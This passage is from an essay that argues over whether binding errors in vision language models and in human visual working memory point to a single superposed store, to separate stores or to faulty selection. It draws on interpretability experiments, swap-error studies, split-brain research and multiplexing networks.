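(Alice + tag 0) + (Bob + tag 1) = (Alice + tag 1) + (Bob + tag 0)

Adding the pairs together would preserve the bindings in a tensor product, where tags are multiplied, but not bindings made with additive tags. A model that relies on additive tags therefore cannot be storing the pairs in a single superposition, at least at the stage where it uses the tags. This is better evidence against simultaneous use than binding errors alone could provide.

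A model can still confuse tags. When Feng and Steinhardt moved one tag towards the other, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. Every name and country was still at its own position, but the model could no longer reliably match them. The curse of generalization can thus apply to the tags, because similar tags are hard to tell apart, even though the objects never share a vector.

The mechanism is widespread but not universal. Tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy in passages with three people and countries, compared with 88% for those passages' own tags and 33% for chance. But Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task in which the model binds differently.

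Models have more trouble with longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists of up to 20 groups, such as people and the foods they love. They copied the activity at the last word of one prompt into another prompt and checked which answer the model gave. When the activity pointed to the first or last group, the model mostly answered from that position. When it pointed to the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from nearby groups. There the models relied more on two other signals, one based on the word in the question and one that points directly to the answer word.

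A blurred index of this kind would make an object's neighbours the most likely wrong answers. That fits the results from photographs of objects in a row, where misbindings matched an immediate neighbour somewhat more often than chance. However, nobody has traced those errors to such an index.

### Looking up an object by its place

In pictures, place can serve as the tag. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* examines this in the model Qwen2-VL-7B, which had to complete a caption that described every object in an image except one. The model's activity suggests three steps:

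1. In layers 5 to 15, the model matches the objects in the caption to the image and retrieves their positions.
2. In layers 18 to 21, certain attention heads work out the position of the remaining object.
3. From layer 21 on, other heads use this position to retrieve the object's colour and shape.

Attention selects a patch by comparing a query with a vector called the patch's key. When Assouel, Campbell and Webb swapped the position component of two objects' keys in the late layers, the model reported the colour of the wrong object in 93% to 99% of cases. The objects' features were intact, so changing the position information used to select a patch was enough to produce a wrong colour.

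They then looked for the same fault in the model's own errors. In scenes with little variety, where objects share many features, the position codes were weaker. On a three-by-three grid, accuracy was 99% with varied objects and 89% with similar ones. On a four-by-four grid, it was 79% and 59%. The researchers replaced the activity at the last token in layer 18 with an average from varied scenes in which the target was in the same place. This raised accuracy on similar objects to 94% and 70%, closing about half of the gap with varied scenes. The replacement supplied the target's position but not its colour or shape. When it corrected an answer, the model must therefore have stored the colour and shape at that position correctly.

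But these errors differ from the standard example, in which a model reports a red circle that isn't there. The scenes with little variety contained every combination of their colours and shapes, nine on the smaller grid and sixteen on the larger one, so any answer that recombined those features named an object in the picture, probably one the caption had already mentioned. The experiment is good evidence of faulty selection, but it could not have detected a false combination.

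It also doesn't explain why the position codes weaken. The three steps suggest a possible reason. To find out which object is missing, the model must first match the caption's colours and shapes to patches, which is harder when several objects share those features. If this is why the codes weaken, overlap between feature codes would still cause the errors, but by disrupting the search for an object rather than corrupting the record of its features.

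*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* complicates the idea that each object has its own token positions. In its experiments with a row of three squares, swapping activity between only the patches that contained the left and right squares did not reliably change the model's answer. Swapping the surrounding strips of background as well did. The encoder evidently spreads information about the order of objects over patches that show no object. In a crowded picture, the strips of different objects would presumably overlap, so their place codes could interfere even where their colours and shapes do not.

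### Stored information and used information

A probe may learn to extract information that the model never uses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and it applies to the classifiers that Savietto and colleagues trained. The 94% across spatial positions is therefore an estimate of what an ideal readout could recover, and a language model may recover much less.

Interventions are the best reply, because they change the information and check whether the answer changes with it. The exchanged tags and keys pass this test, as do the probes for spatial order in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*. Adding the probes' learned directions to every image position corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4b's errors about spatial relations in photographs and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while random directions corrected 10% and 13%. The researchers set the strength of the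 change separately for each picture, which inflates these figures, but the gains persisted when they chose the strength on one set of pictures and tested it on another.

The reply is incomplete because most interventions start from questions that the model answers correctly. They show that a mechanism is at work when binding succeeds, but not that the right pairing was still available when binding failed. Two interventions come closest to showing this. Replacing the position codes removed only a little under half of the errors on the smaller grid and about a quarter on the larger one, and amplifying the order signals corrected roughly half of the errors in photographs. Both interventions strengthen information about place, so we know much less about whether colours and shapes remain correctly paired in the pictures that the models get wrong.

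### Faulty selection in people

The clearest human cases come from memory. In a typical experiment, people memorise several items, see a cue that identifies one of them and report another of its features. Psychologists call it a swap error when people report a feature of a different item. In *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024) attribute such errors to selecting the wrong item from a set that the brain remembers correctly. In *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability*, McMaster, Tomić and colleagues (2022) varied how precisely people could remember the cue feature. People made more swap errors when they remembered that feature less precisely, and the researchers could predict how many from how accurately people reported the same feature when asked to.

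The explanation is still disputed. *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance* mentions studies that treat swaps as informed guesses, and models in which most swaps are unrelated to the cue. A swap in memory may also have a different cause from an illusory conjunction in perception.

*The Function and Fallibility of Feature Integration*, by Lins, Schneegans and colleagues, describes a model of perception in which binding errors arise during selection. One map represents shape by place and another represents colour by place, and they are linked only by a map of attended places. If the task is to report the colour of the X, the model strengthens the X in the shape map. This activates the corresponding place in the attention map, which strengthens the colour at that place. The connections are coarse, so a neighbouring letter also gets some of the extra activity.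 Sometimes the peak of attention shifts towards the neighbour and the model selects the neighbour's colour.

Both maps are correct throughout, so comparing them place by place would give every correct pairing. The model made binding errors between adjacent letters on about 12% of trials, close to the 13% in the human experiment it was designed to match. Like people, it tended to locate the illusory letter halfway between the two real ones. Errors between letters that were not adjacent occurred on about 1% of trials in the model and 4% in people, although the experiment counted trials somewhat differently. Coarse selection therefore explains errors between neighbours better than errors at a distance. The model also combines two of the readings, because it stores colour and shape separately but the error still arises in selection.

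Recordings of brain activity give the selection account less support than one might expect. In *Neural Correlates of Visual Feature Binding*, Ro, Pierce and colleagues showed 18 people a triangle and a diamond of different colours on one side of the screen for 150 milliseconds. To divert their attention, participants first had to compare two letters beside the shapes. They then reported the triangle's colour and orientation. They reported both correctly on 35% of trials. On 23% they gave the right orientation but the diamond's colour, which counted as an illusory conjunction. The remaining trials contained other errors.

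An early response linked to spatial attention was about 12% smaller on trials with other errors than on correct trials, but was not reduced on trials with illusory conjunctions. A later response linked to visual short-term memory, from 300 milliseconds on, was a little over half its normal size for both kinds of error. Ro and colleagues conclude that binding happens between 200 and 300 milliseconds, after attention reaches the display and before the object enters memory. If they are right, the participants did not store the correct combination in memory and then misread it.

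That conclusion is compatible with people selecting the wrong shape within the display. The early response measures attention to the left or right side of the screen, and both shapes were on the same side, so the response would be the same whether people had focused on the triangle or the diamond.

The categories were also not clearly distinct. People gave the wrong orientation with the diamond's colour on 17% of trials. If the wrong orientations came from guessing, people must have guessed the right orientation about as often, and those trials would make up most of the 23% counted as illusory conjunctions. The two kinds of error would then largely be the same mistake about colour, differing only in whether the orientation guess was right.

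### Where objects meet in a transformer

A readout can produce the pattern of errors that usually suggests interference in a shared representation. Imagine a picture of one red square and n green circles, each stored perfectly at its own position, and a question about the square's colour. Suppose that a single attention head gives the square nine times as much weight as each circle and copies the colours it finds to the position that produces the answer. That position receives

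red: 9 / (9 + n)

green: n / (9 + n)

With five circles, red outweighs green by 64% to 36%. With nine, the two are equal, and with twenty, green outweighs red by 69% to 31%, so the model reports a green square. If every circle had its own colour, red would outweigh each of them by nine to one, however many circles there were. Errors thus increase with the number of objects and with the features they share, as Campbell and colleagues found, even though the objects are stored correctly. The numbers are only illustrative, because a real model has many heads and can sharpen its attention over several layers.

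This collision is competition in a shared medium, in the sense of simultaneous use, because one vector holds the colours of all the objects at once. But the medium is a single token position in some of the layers, and its content depends on the question, so a question about the circles would produce a different mixture from the same stored objects. The scene itself remains spread over the image positions, so this token position is not the medium in which the network represents it.

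Some selection errors involve even less sharing. If attention puts nearly all its weight on the wrong object, the answer position receives only that object's features, and nothing is superposed. The objects compete only when attention calculates the weights by dividing each object's score by the sum of all the scores. The choice rule of Nurisso and colleagues has the same form and also works with objects in separate compartments.

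Measuring the answer position on individual error trials could show which of these happens. A mixture would contain both red and green, while a wrong selection would contain only green. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that answers were spread over neighbouring groups, but this result can't distinguish the two possibilities because it is pooled over many trials. A model that sharply picked one neighbour on each trial, but not always the same one, would produce a similar spread.

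In the argument from interference, binding errors are evidence of simultaneous use. Errors caused by pooling at the answer position would support that inference, but only for the narrow channel through which the model answers a question. If the model instead selects the wrong object outright, its errors would not support the inference even for that channel.

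## Which errors distinguish one store from several

All three readings predict binding errors, so seeing one should barely change anyone's opinion about which reading is right. Suppose that a network with one superposed store has a 90% chance of making such errors on some test, and that a network with separate stores has an 80% chance. (These figures and the next ones are only illustrative.) Someone who began with even odds and then saw errors should put the probability of one store at

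0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

Now suppose the errors form a pattern that has an 80% chance of appearing with one store and a 20% chance with separate stores. Seeing that pattern gives

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

Moving the odds that far would take twelve independent observations of ordinary errors, and further errors from the same network are not independent. Finding no errors in a network would be stronger evidence than finding ordinary ones, because the probability of finding none is 10% with one store and 20% with separate stores. It would lower the probability of one store to 33%.

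### What each reading predicts

The table shows which errors to expect under a pure form of each reading. Separate stores have two columns because stores that share a map of places behave very differently from stores that share nothing.

| Change or observation | One superposed store | Separate stores, no link | Separate stores linked by place | Correct storage, faulty selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
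| More objects | More errors | More errors | More errors | More errors |
| More similar objects | More errors if their tags are similar | No more errors, and fewer if objects share a feature | More errors between close neighbours | More errors if they are similar in the cued feature |
| A wider network | Far fewer errors | No change | Fewer errors if places become more precise | No change unless selection becomes more precise |
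| Having to remember colour as well as shape | Worse memory for shape | No change | No change | No change |
| Two features of the same wrong object reported together | Often | Only by chance | Often if the network must first find the place, otherwise by chance | Often if one selection serves both reports |

Most experiments on vision language models vary the number of objects, the only manipulation for which every reading predicts the same result. Varying similarity is more useful, but only if the experimenter distinguishes the cue feature from the reported feature. Width and memory load look like the best tests of a single store, but hardly anyone has applied them to binding errors in large models.

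The errors in the bottom row, where an object's features go wrong together, can happen with one store or with several. In a superposed store, a wrong object's colour and shape both leak into the result if its tag resembles the right object's tag, so they tend to appear together. Other noise in the result affects colour and shape separately. Features that go wrong together are therefore a sign that the network selected or retrieved a whole object.

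### Errors that follow the cue

The most detailed tests come from research on people's visual working memory, the short-term store for things just seen. In *Neural Architecture for Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory*, Schneegans and Bays (2017) showed eight people six coloured discs on an invisible ring for two seconds. After a one-second blank, the participants either saw one of the colours and marked its place, or saw one of the places and set its colour. They responded on continuous scales, so the researchers could measure how far each response was from the correct disc and from the other five.

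People made swap errors only when the wrong disc resembled the target in the cued feature. In these errors, they picked the place of a disc with a similar colour when the cue was a colour, and the colour of a nearby disc when the cue was a place. In the best-fitting model, swap errors occurred on about 50% of trials with a colour cue and 16% with a place cue.

This asymmetry is hard to explain by ambiguity alone. Someone who remembered a list of colours and a list of places, but not how they matched, would make errors equally often in both directions. McMaster and colleagues make this argument and also reason that if the brain stored the pairings separately from the features, that store should sometimes fail by itself and cause swaps unrelated to the cue. They didn't need such swaps to explain the errors, because imprecise memory for the cue was enough to predict them. When the cue was the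 orientation of an ellipse, people chose the wrong place on 48% of trials with the most elongated ellipses and 65% with the roundest, whose orientation is hardest to remember.

These results count against separate stores with no link, but they fit a superposed store and faulty selection about equally well. Oberauer and Lin's interference model is an example of a superposed store. It represents memory as a single space, with the cue feature on one axis and the report feature on the other, and each item adds strength at the point where its two features meet. A cue activates everything near its value, so items with similar cue features compete for the response. Grouping this model with shared-resource models is misleading, since a talk abstract from the University of Oxford's *Neuroscience Seminar* presents it as an alternative to theories in which a fixed resource limits memory. The items interfere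 in a shared space, and no quantity has to be divided among them.

The interference model also allows for swaps that do not depend on the cue, but it fitted the data of McMaster and colleagues better without this component. A version of Schneegans and Bays's model fitted better still. That model decodes each item from separate activity, so the comparison does not support superposition. But Schneegans and Bays write that they separated the items to make the calculations possible, and that they expect the brain to combine them in one population of neurons, as in the model that Matthey, Bays and Dayan (2015) call a palimpsest, so the good fit is not evidence against superposition either.

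Patterns of swap errors across conditions are safer evidence than a single swap rate. A response far from the target can be a swap, a guess or an imprecise memory, and the estimated rate depends on how a method separates the three. Williams, Robinson and Brady (2022) state in a title that no measure of swaps is free of theory. Bays (2016), in *Evaluating and excluding swap errors in analogue tests of working memory*, estimated that swaps make up more than a third of responses with eight items, considerably more than earlier methods had suggested. In McMaster and colleagues' data, when people reported the orientation of the roundest ellipses, one method gave a swap rate of 15% and another gave 39%, although directly comparing responses with the other ellipses' orientations showed no sign of swaps.

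### Whether two features go astray together

Schneegans and Bays tested how people bind colour to orientation by showing another eight people six coloured bars. The cue was now the colour or orientation of one bar, and participants had to report the bar's other feature and its place. The researchers compared two models. In one, the brain binds colour and orientation directly to each other and also to place. In the other, it binds colour and orientation only to place, so getting from a colour to an orientation requires finding the place first.

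After fitting, both models reproduced the spread of errors and the effect of similarity almost perfectly, so the frequency of errors and the items people confused could not distinguish between them. The models differed in the correlation they predicted between errors in the two responses. Direct binding predicted a correlation of about 0.02, while binding through place predicted 0.34 with an orientation cue and 0.30 with a colour cue. The observed correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, respectively.

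Trials on which people chose the wrong bar's place give even clearer evidence. The other feature they reported clustered around that bar's value, with no tendency towards the correct one. The clustering was about as tight as it was around the correct value when people chose the right bar. The pattern was the same when people reported the place last, so reporting the place first did not cause it.

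The features of one bar seem to stay together, as a model in which memory holds whole objects would predict, so this result could be mistaken for evidence of a single store. In Swan and Wyble's binding pool model, different items share neural resources. An object's place, colour and orientation are all tied to a token that stands for the object, and none of the three has a special role. Schneegans and Bays reject this model because of what happens when the cue is a place. The next table shows their reasoning.

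| How memory binds features | Cue is a colour: errors in place and orientation | Cue is a place: errors in colour and orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole objects, as in the binding pool | Occur together | Occur together |
| Every pair of features directly | Independent | Independent |
| Colour to place and orientation to place | Occur together | Independent |

Earlier experiments with place cues had found only weak correlations between errors in colour and orientation. If that is right, only the last row of the table fits the results from both kinds of cue. Memory would then have one map for colour and another for orientation, linked by place. The correlations do not show whether several objects overlap within each map.

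The argument has a limit, which Schneegans and Bays mention: people can also remember objects that appear one after another in the same location. Schneegans, Harrison and Bays (2021) later described binding that does not depend on location for objects shown in sequence, so location may be the usual link but not the only one.

### Do an object's features fail independently?

The right-hand column of the table relies partly on *Object Features Fail Independently in Visual Working Memory* (Fougnie and Alvarez, 2011). Participants saw five coloured triangles for 1.2 seconds and then reported the colour and orientation of one of them. The researchers selected trials on which one response was off by more than three standard deviations, and so was presumably a guess. On these trials the other response still clustered around the correct value. People had evidently forgotten one feature of an object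 while remembering the other.

Ramaty and Luria (2025), in *Feature-Based Versus Object-Based Representation in Visual Working Memory*, object that this analysis discards most of the data, and that reporting one feature may disturb memory for the other. They repeated the experiment with 16 people and 540 trials each, and kept every trial. They sorted the trials into five equal groups by how accurately people had reported one feature, then calculated the accuracy of the other feature in each group. If the two accuracies were independent, the slope across groups would be zero. The slope was −0.49 for both features, so when people remembered one feature less accurately, they tended to remember the other less accurately too. In four further experiments with shorter displays, unfamiliar shapes or a single click for both responses, the slopes were between −0.19 and −0.43, all clearly different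 from zero.

Ramaty and Luria conclude that memory holds objects as bound units. But separate stores can produce the same slope if people attend to some objects more than others. Suppose that people remember each feature of a well-attended object with a probability of 90% and each feature of a neglected one with 50%, that the two features of any given object fail independently, and that half of the objects are well attended. If someone has remembered the colour of an object, the probability that they have also remembered its orientation is

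(0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.5²) / 0.7 = 76%

If they have forgotten the colour, it is 57%. The 19-point difference comes entirely from attention. To get around this, an experimenter would have to check whether both wrong responses came from the same wrong object, as Schneegans and Bays did for colour and orientation cues.

Ramaty and Luria defend bound units by arguing that memory could hold an object's features together and still lose them one at a time, because forgetting may be a different process from remembering. That may be true, but it removes the theory's most distinctive prediction, that an object's features are forgotten together. A single store that can lose features separately is hard to tell from two stores that usually both succeed.

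The two sets of results are compatible if separation is a matter of degree. Fougnie and Alvarez predicted that errors in two features would be less independent the more the features' neural codes overlap during perception. They found that errors were less independent for pairs that people encode jointly.

### Loading one feature to test another

If colour and shape compete for one store, remembering colours should make shapes harder to remember. How one loads the store turns out to matter. Imagine a store that ties each object's colour and shape to its place by multiplication and adds everything up:

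M = p₁(c₁ + s₁) + … + p_K(c_K + s_K)

Multiplying M by p₁ retrieves the first object's shape along with 2K − 1 unwanted terms. By the same reasoning as for crosstalk in the simpler sum,

signal / noise = √(d / (2K − 1))

Without the colours, the ratio would be √(d / (K − 1)), so adding them lowers it by 37% for three objects. But the number of terms is the same whether the objects are all red or all different colours. With this kind of store, remembering colour should impair performance, but varied colours should impair it no more than identical ones, unless the network detects the repetition and stores the colour only once.

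Most of the available experiments vary how many different feature values the objects have. In *Different features are stored independently in visual working memory*, Markov, Tiurina and Utochkin showed people three triangles that had one colour or three between them, and one orientation or three. More colours worsened memory for colour and more orientations worsened memory for orientation, but neither significantly affected memory for the other feature. Markov and colleagues take this as support for separate capacities, although by the calculation above, a single superposed store could give the same result.

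The next experiment put the colours on circles and the orientations on separate white triangles. This time, the colours interfered with memory for the orientations. With a single orientation to remember, going from one colour to three lowered the estimated probability of remembering it from 96% to 91%. With three orientations, the same increase in colours raised the typical error from about 25° to 32°. Orientations had no such effect on memory for colours. When the circles and triangles overlapped to form three two-part objects, the interference was again not significant, so the display's complexity was not the cause.

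If colour and orientation were held in two stores defined only by feature, it should not matter whether they belonged to the same object. Because it does matter, Markov and colleagues suggest a hierarchy, with separate features at the lower level and objects at the upper level. The lack of interference for integrated objects is also less certain than it seems. Their typical orientation error was about 15° to 17° with one colour and 18° to 19° with three. This difference is in the same direction as for separated objects, and a small effect could easily go undetected in groups of 15 to 19 people.

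A better test is whether remembering colour at all impairs memory for other features, and the evidence is mixed. In an early experiment that Ramaty and Luria describe, people remembered two features of each object as well as one. Markov and colleagues cite later experiments in which a second feature made memories less precise but did not reduce the number of items people remembered. A single store would explain the loss of precision, but so would dividing attention between two features while looking at the display.

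### When two sides do not compete

A lack of interference has been more convincing evidence of separate stores where it follows a known anatomical division. The left half of the visual field projects to the right half of the brain, and vice versa. In *Independent Resources for Attentional Tracking in the Left and Right Visual Hemifields*, Alvarez and Cavanagh (2005) asked people to track several moving targets among identical objects. According to *Transfer of Learning between Hemifields in Multiple Object Tracking*, the objects moved within two quadrants of the screen at a time. Four targets were either split between left and right or all on one side, two above the centre and two below.

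People could track nearly twice as many targets when the targets were spread over both sides of the visual field as when they were all on one side. This is close to what would happen if each side had its own resource, because two targets on the left would then be as easy to track with two more on the right as without them. If one resource served the whole field, dividing the targets between the sides should make no difference. Distance is an unlikely explanation, since a quadrant is about as close to the one above or below it as to the one beside it.

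But tracking moving dots requires little binding, because the dots all look alike. In *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking*, Hudson, Howe and Little (2012) found that the advantage of using both sides of the visual field shrank when people had to remember which target was which. Even without that requirement, the two sides were not completely independent. In *Anatomical constraints on attention*, Alvarez, Gill and Cavanagh (2012) note that the sides operate independently in tracking but not in visual search, and attribute the independence to attending to several places at once. So people may have separate resources for tracking locations but a more unified one for knowing which object is where, and the unified one is what matters for binding errors.

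Strong and Alvarez (2020), in *Hemifield-specific control of spatial attention and working memory*, say that better performance with targets on both sides of the visual field is not conclusive evidence of separate control. They instead measured how much performance drops when a target crosses from one side to the other, because only a system with separate controls has to transfer the target between them.

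Split-brain patients provide evidence closer to an intervention, because surgeons have cut their corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, usually to treat epilepsy. Holtzman and Gazzaniga reported in 1985 that such patients could do better than controls on some double tasks. Later drawing experiments show the same kind of advantage. According to *The Allocation of Attention to Learning of Goal-Directed Actions*, patients who see a different shape on each side can draw both at once, one with each hand, without either drawing distorting the other. When people with intact brains try this, each shape affects the other, and they take much longer to start than when the two shapes are the same.

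Cutting a connection removed the interference while the shapes and hands stayed the same, so the interference must have depended on that connection. This is far stronger evidence than a correlation between errors, although it concerns the planning of movements. The two systems interfered through a channel between them, but before surgery an observer might have concluded that both hands relied on one medium. Interference can therefore come from two stores that communicate, as well as from one store that two tasks share.

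An advantage over controls also has to be measured against the right baseline. People respond faster when a signal appears on both sides than when it appears on one, and split-brain patients gain more from the second signal than controls do. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy* discusses models in which patients gain more only because they respond slowly to a single signal. Suppose controls take 300 milliseconds with one signal and 280 with two, while patients take 400 and 350. The patients gain 50 milliseconds and the controls gain 20, but the patients are slower in both conditions.

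### Networks trained to do two tasks at once

In artificial networks, researchers can check whether tasks that interfere share a representation. Musslick, Cohen and colleagues have studied this in networks that learn several tasks. Suppose a network must name the colour of an object on the left and press a key for the colour of an object on the right. If both tasks use the same colour units, what it learns in one carries over to the other. But if it does both at once, the units represent two colours without indicating which one each response should use. With separate colour units, the network can do both tasks at once but has to learn about colour twice.

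*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) connects this tradeoff to an older dispute in psychology about why people have difficulty doing two things at once. The cause may be a single central controller, or local competition between tasks that need the same representations. If the competition is local, interference between two tasks is evidence that those tasks share representations, but it is little evidence about whether the rest of the system is unified.

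*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) reports experiments in which training changed the degree of sharing. All the networks began with highly shared representations. Some practised only one task at a time, and others spent up to 90% of their training on several tasks at once. The more a network multitasked, the less its representations of the tasks correlated and the more slowly it learned.

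This result supports the inference from interference to sharing, since the networks moved away from shared representations when sharing hurt performance. It also suggests that if objects interfere in vision language models because they share a representation, training on crowded scenes should reduce both the errors and the overlap between objects' codes, but slow learning. If a model learns to avoid the errors while its codes stay the same, it has probably improved its selection instead. However, tasks differ from objects because a network can permanently allocate units to a task, while the objects that will appear together aren't known in advance.

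### Tests on trained networks

For large models, switching off a random share of a trained network's units would be a cleaner test of width than training several versions that differ only in layer size. Training several versions would be the most direct test, but the wider ones may also learn different codes, perhaps with more units for particular combinations. When units are switched off, crosstalk in a superposed store should cause many more binding errors, while the error rate of an ambiguous code should stay the same, at least until the damage makes the features unrecognisable. Single-object pictures would serve as the control, because they show how much the damage impairs recognition in general.

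Removing selected units can test whether a network has separate stores. If colour and shape have their own stores, some lesion should destroy memory for colour and leave shape nearly intact, and another should do the reverse. Johnston and Freedman point out that two kinds of feature can occupy different directions in the activity of the same units, so the experimenter should remove directions as well as units. Steering with concept vectors already changes an object's reported colour along such a direction, but we lack a measurement of how much this impairs the report of its shape. If a store merges colour and shape into a product, no direction should carry one without the other.

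Researchers could give objects separate channels by blocking attention between the patches of different objects in the image encoder. Unlike splitting a scene into several images, as Campbell and colleagues did, this keeps the objects' size, detail and position the same. Background patches can relay information from one object to another, so each object would need its own strip of background. A control would block the same number of links within the background. If separating the objects reduced errors and the control did not, the objects must have been interfering with each other in the encoder. If separating them made no difference, researchers could look for the interference in the language model.

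Removing one object is probably the most informative intervention. Suppose a model sees a picture of a red square and a green circle and wrongly reports a green square. If the circle is erased from the picture, the error should disappear under almost any explanation. A more telling test lets the encoder process the whole picture, then replaces the circle's vectors with background vectors before they reach the language model. If the model now reports the square's colour correctly, the encoder had kept that colour intact and the circle was competing with it later. If the model still says "green", the circle's colour had already entered the square's vectors. The background strips would need the same treatment, and a second control should remove an object whose colour the model did not wrongly report.

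The experiment with coloured bars would be easy to repeat on a vision language model. Each picture would contain six letters in different colours and places. The researcher would give a colour and ask for the letter and the place, or give a place and ask for the letter and the colour. People have to answer the two questions one after the other, so the first answer may affect the second. A model can avoid this by answering each question in a separate run on the same picture.

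When both answers are wrong but match objects in the picture, they would match the same object one time in five if the errors were independent and fell equally on the five other letters. The real baseline would be somewhat higher because the model is more likely to confuse neighbours, and the researcher could estimate it from how often the model chooses each letter in each task. If the two answers agreed much more often than that baseline for colour cues but not for place cues, the model would have the same arrangement that Schneegans and Bays propose for people. Agreement above the baseline for both kinds of cue would suggest that the model retrieves whole objects, and the lesion tests could then show whether those objects share a store.

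## Whether a shared medium would show a unified mind

Suppose the lesion and attention-blocking tests all favoured a shared medium, and a network's binding errors arose because several objects occupied the same units at once. Concluding that the network has a unified mind would still take three further steps, and the binding errors do not support the premises of those steps.

| Step | Premise it needs |
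|---|---|
| From a shared medium to representational unity | Contents that occupy the same units at once are parts of one representation |
| From representational unity to access unity | The processes behind reasoning, report and action can use the parts of one representation together |
| From access unity to phenomenal unity | The system has experiences, and it experiences together whatever it can use together |

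The first premise is ambiguous. It may mean only that a single vector carries all the contents. That is true by definition, but the argument then depends entirely on its remaining steps. Or it may mean that the network integrates the contents, for example by comparing two objects or using one to interpret the other. This is closer to what people usually mean by a unified representation, but it doesn't follow from the contents sharing units.

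### From interference to joint use

The best argument for the first two steps starts from a case in which two objects cannot be confused with each other. Ann sees only a red square, and Ben, in another room, sees only a green circle. Ann may still say she saw a red circle, but Ben's circle cannot have caused her mistake. For one object to regularly cause errors in reports about another, their representations must be connected somewhere. Split-brain patients also illustrate this, since the shapes they drew with their two hands stopped distorting each other after surgeons cut the connection between their brain hemispheres.

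Contents can be connected without being integrated, but the two usually go together. A vision language model uses the same language model to answer questions about every object in a picture, so it can usually compare objects that interfere with each other while it produces an answer. People can likewise compare most of the things they confuse. Binding errors in an unfamiliar system are therefore some evidence that it can use the confused objects together. The strength of this evidence depends on how often contents interfere in systems that never relate them to each other.

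### Networks that process unrelated inputs together

Engineers have built networks of exactly this kind to save computing time. A multiplexing network combines several unrelated inputs, processes the mixture in a single run and then produces a separate answer for each input. Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues (2022), in *DataMUX*, made one from a transformer with 12 layers and vectors of 768 entries. In one version, it processes N sentences like this:

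1. The network multiplies every word vector in a sentence, entry by entry, by a fixed random vector. Each sentence has its own random vector, which serves as its tag.
2. It averages the first words of all the sentences into one vector, the second words into another, and so on. The mixture is then about as long as a single sentence.
3. The transformer processes the mixture as it would an ordinary sentence.
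4. A final stage recovers a separate vector for each sentence, and a classifier uses it to give that sentence's answer.

At each position, the mixture is the same kind of sum of tagged patterns that produces crosstalk between objects, except that the patterns come from unrelated sentences. It is also a shared medium in the sense that the same 768 units carry a word from every sentence at the same time.

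After preliminary training, the network could reproduce nearly every word of up to 20 mixed sentences. With 40 inputs, its accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by only 2%. For MNLI, a harder task, Murahari and colleagues report a loss of under 4% in their abstract but 10% to 15% in their results.

Each input in MNLI is a pair of sentences, and the network has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It therefore has to relate the sentences within each pair while keeping 40 pairs apart, and all of them occupy the same vectors. So knowing that two sentences share a medium isn't enough to tell whether the network integrates them.

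Image classifiers show the decline in accuracy more clearly. In *MIMONets*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023) combined each image with a random key, added the results, passed the sum through a network and used a second set of keys to separate the outputs. A later paper, *Semantic Multiplexing*, reports a similarly gradual decline. The table gives each network's percentage of correct answers, including that of a simple network that Murahari and colleagues trained on handwritten digits.

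| Network | 1 input | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menet and colleagues, 10 kinds of image | 97.5 | 96.9 | 95.6 | – |
| Menet and colleagues, 100 kinds of image | 83.2 | 82.3 | 78.4 | – |
| *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) | – | 97.0 | – | 93.1 |
| Murahari and colleagues, digits | about 95 | – | – | about 78 |

When Murahari and colleagues left out the tags and averaged the pictures of digits, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to 1/N. This is the same ambiguity as in the four-unit network, on a larger scale. When a network gives one picture's digit as the answer for another, it is in effect making a binding error between pictures that were never part of the same scene.

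Tags remove this ambiguity, but inputs can still interfere with one another through attention. Murahari and colleagues describe a theoretical version of their network in which a head adds up the attention scores of all the sentences and applies the resulting weights to each sentence. Suppose there are ten positions and the third matters to sentence A, with a score of 4 against 0 for the rest. Alone, sentence A would put 86% of its attention on the third position. If sentence B has a score of 4 at the seventh position and 0 elsewhere, both sentences put 47% on the third position and 47% on the seventh, so sentence A draws nearly half its information from a position that matters only to sentence B.

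A network could avoid this by using each head to process a single sentence. But cutting the heads from twelve to two made little difference to performance, and Murahari and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't fully explain what the trained networks do.

Menet and colleagues argue that this blurring is a serious fault, and that the tasks in the *DataMUX* paper did not reveal it because they did not require attention. They trained a version of DataMUX on two tasks that do require attention, one of which was recalling which item had appeared beside a given cue. With two sequences at a time, it scored 20% and 6%, while an ordinary transformer with one sequence scored 98% and 100%. Their own design scored 97% and 99% with two sequences. It uses a form of attention in which the scores of different inputs barely mix, and it separates the inputs again after each layer. Menet and colleagues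 were promoting a rival method, but they say they tried hard to train DataMUX.

In these networks, the influence of one input on another is noise that engineers try to remove, and they largely succeed. Murahari and colleagues mixed each of ten inputs with 30 different sets of other inputs, and the vectors recovered for each of the ten stayed close together. They judged this from a plot that shows clusters better than small shifts, so they may have missed some influence.

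A shared medium, interference and even confusion can therefore occur without integration. Multiplexing networks are unusual because their designers wanted the inputs to stay separate, but the readout and the training produce that separation. The same medium would suit integration just as well. A four-channel network from Menet and colleagues can take four different images and give four answers, or take the same image four times and average the results into one answer. On the harder set of images, it was right 78.2% of the time in the first mode and 82.5% in the second. Both modes use the same weights and channels, but only the second combines the channels' contents. *RevMUX* (2024) studies multiplexing for language models whose main network is already trained and stays fixed, so the medium need not come from training on mixtures.

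### Joint use without interference

Integration also doesn't require a shared medium. A system could store a red square in one slot and a green circle in another, and a later stage could compare their colours. The system could then report that the colours differ and act on the difference, but neither object could take on the other's colour, because the slots have no units in common. A conjunctive code with entirely separate units for a red square and a green circle would allow the same comparison, also without any exchange of colours.

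The comparison stage has to receive both colours to compare them, but it needn't be a shared medium that holds both in the same units. It could receive them on separate connections and output only the answer "different". Both colours would then be available together without any superposition that could mix them up.

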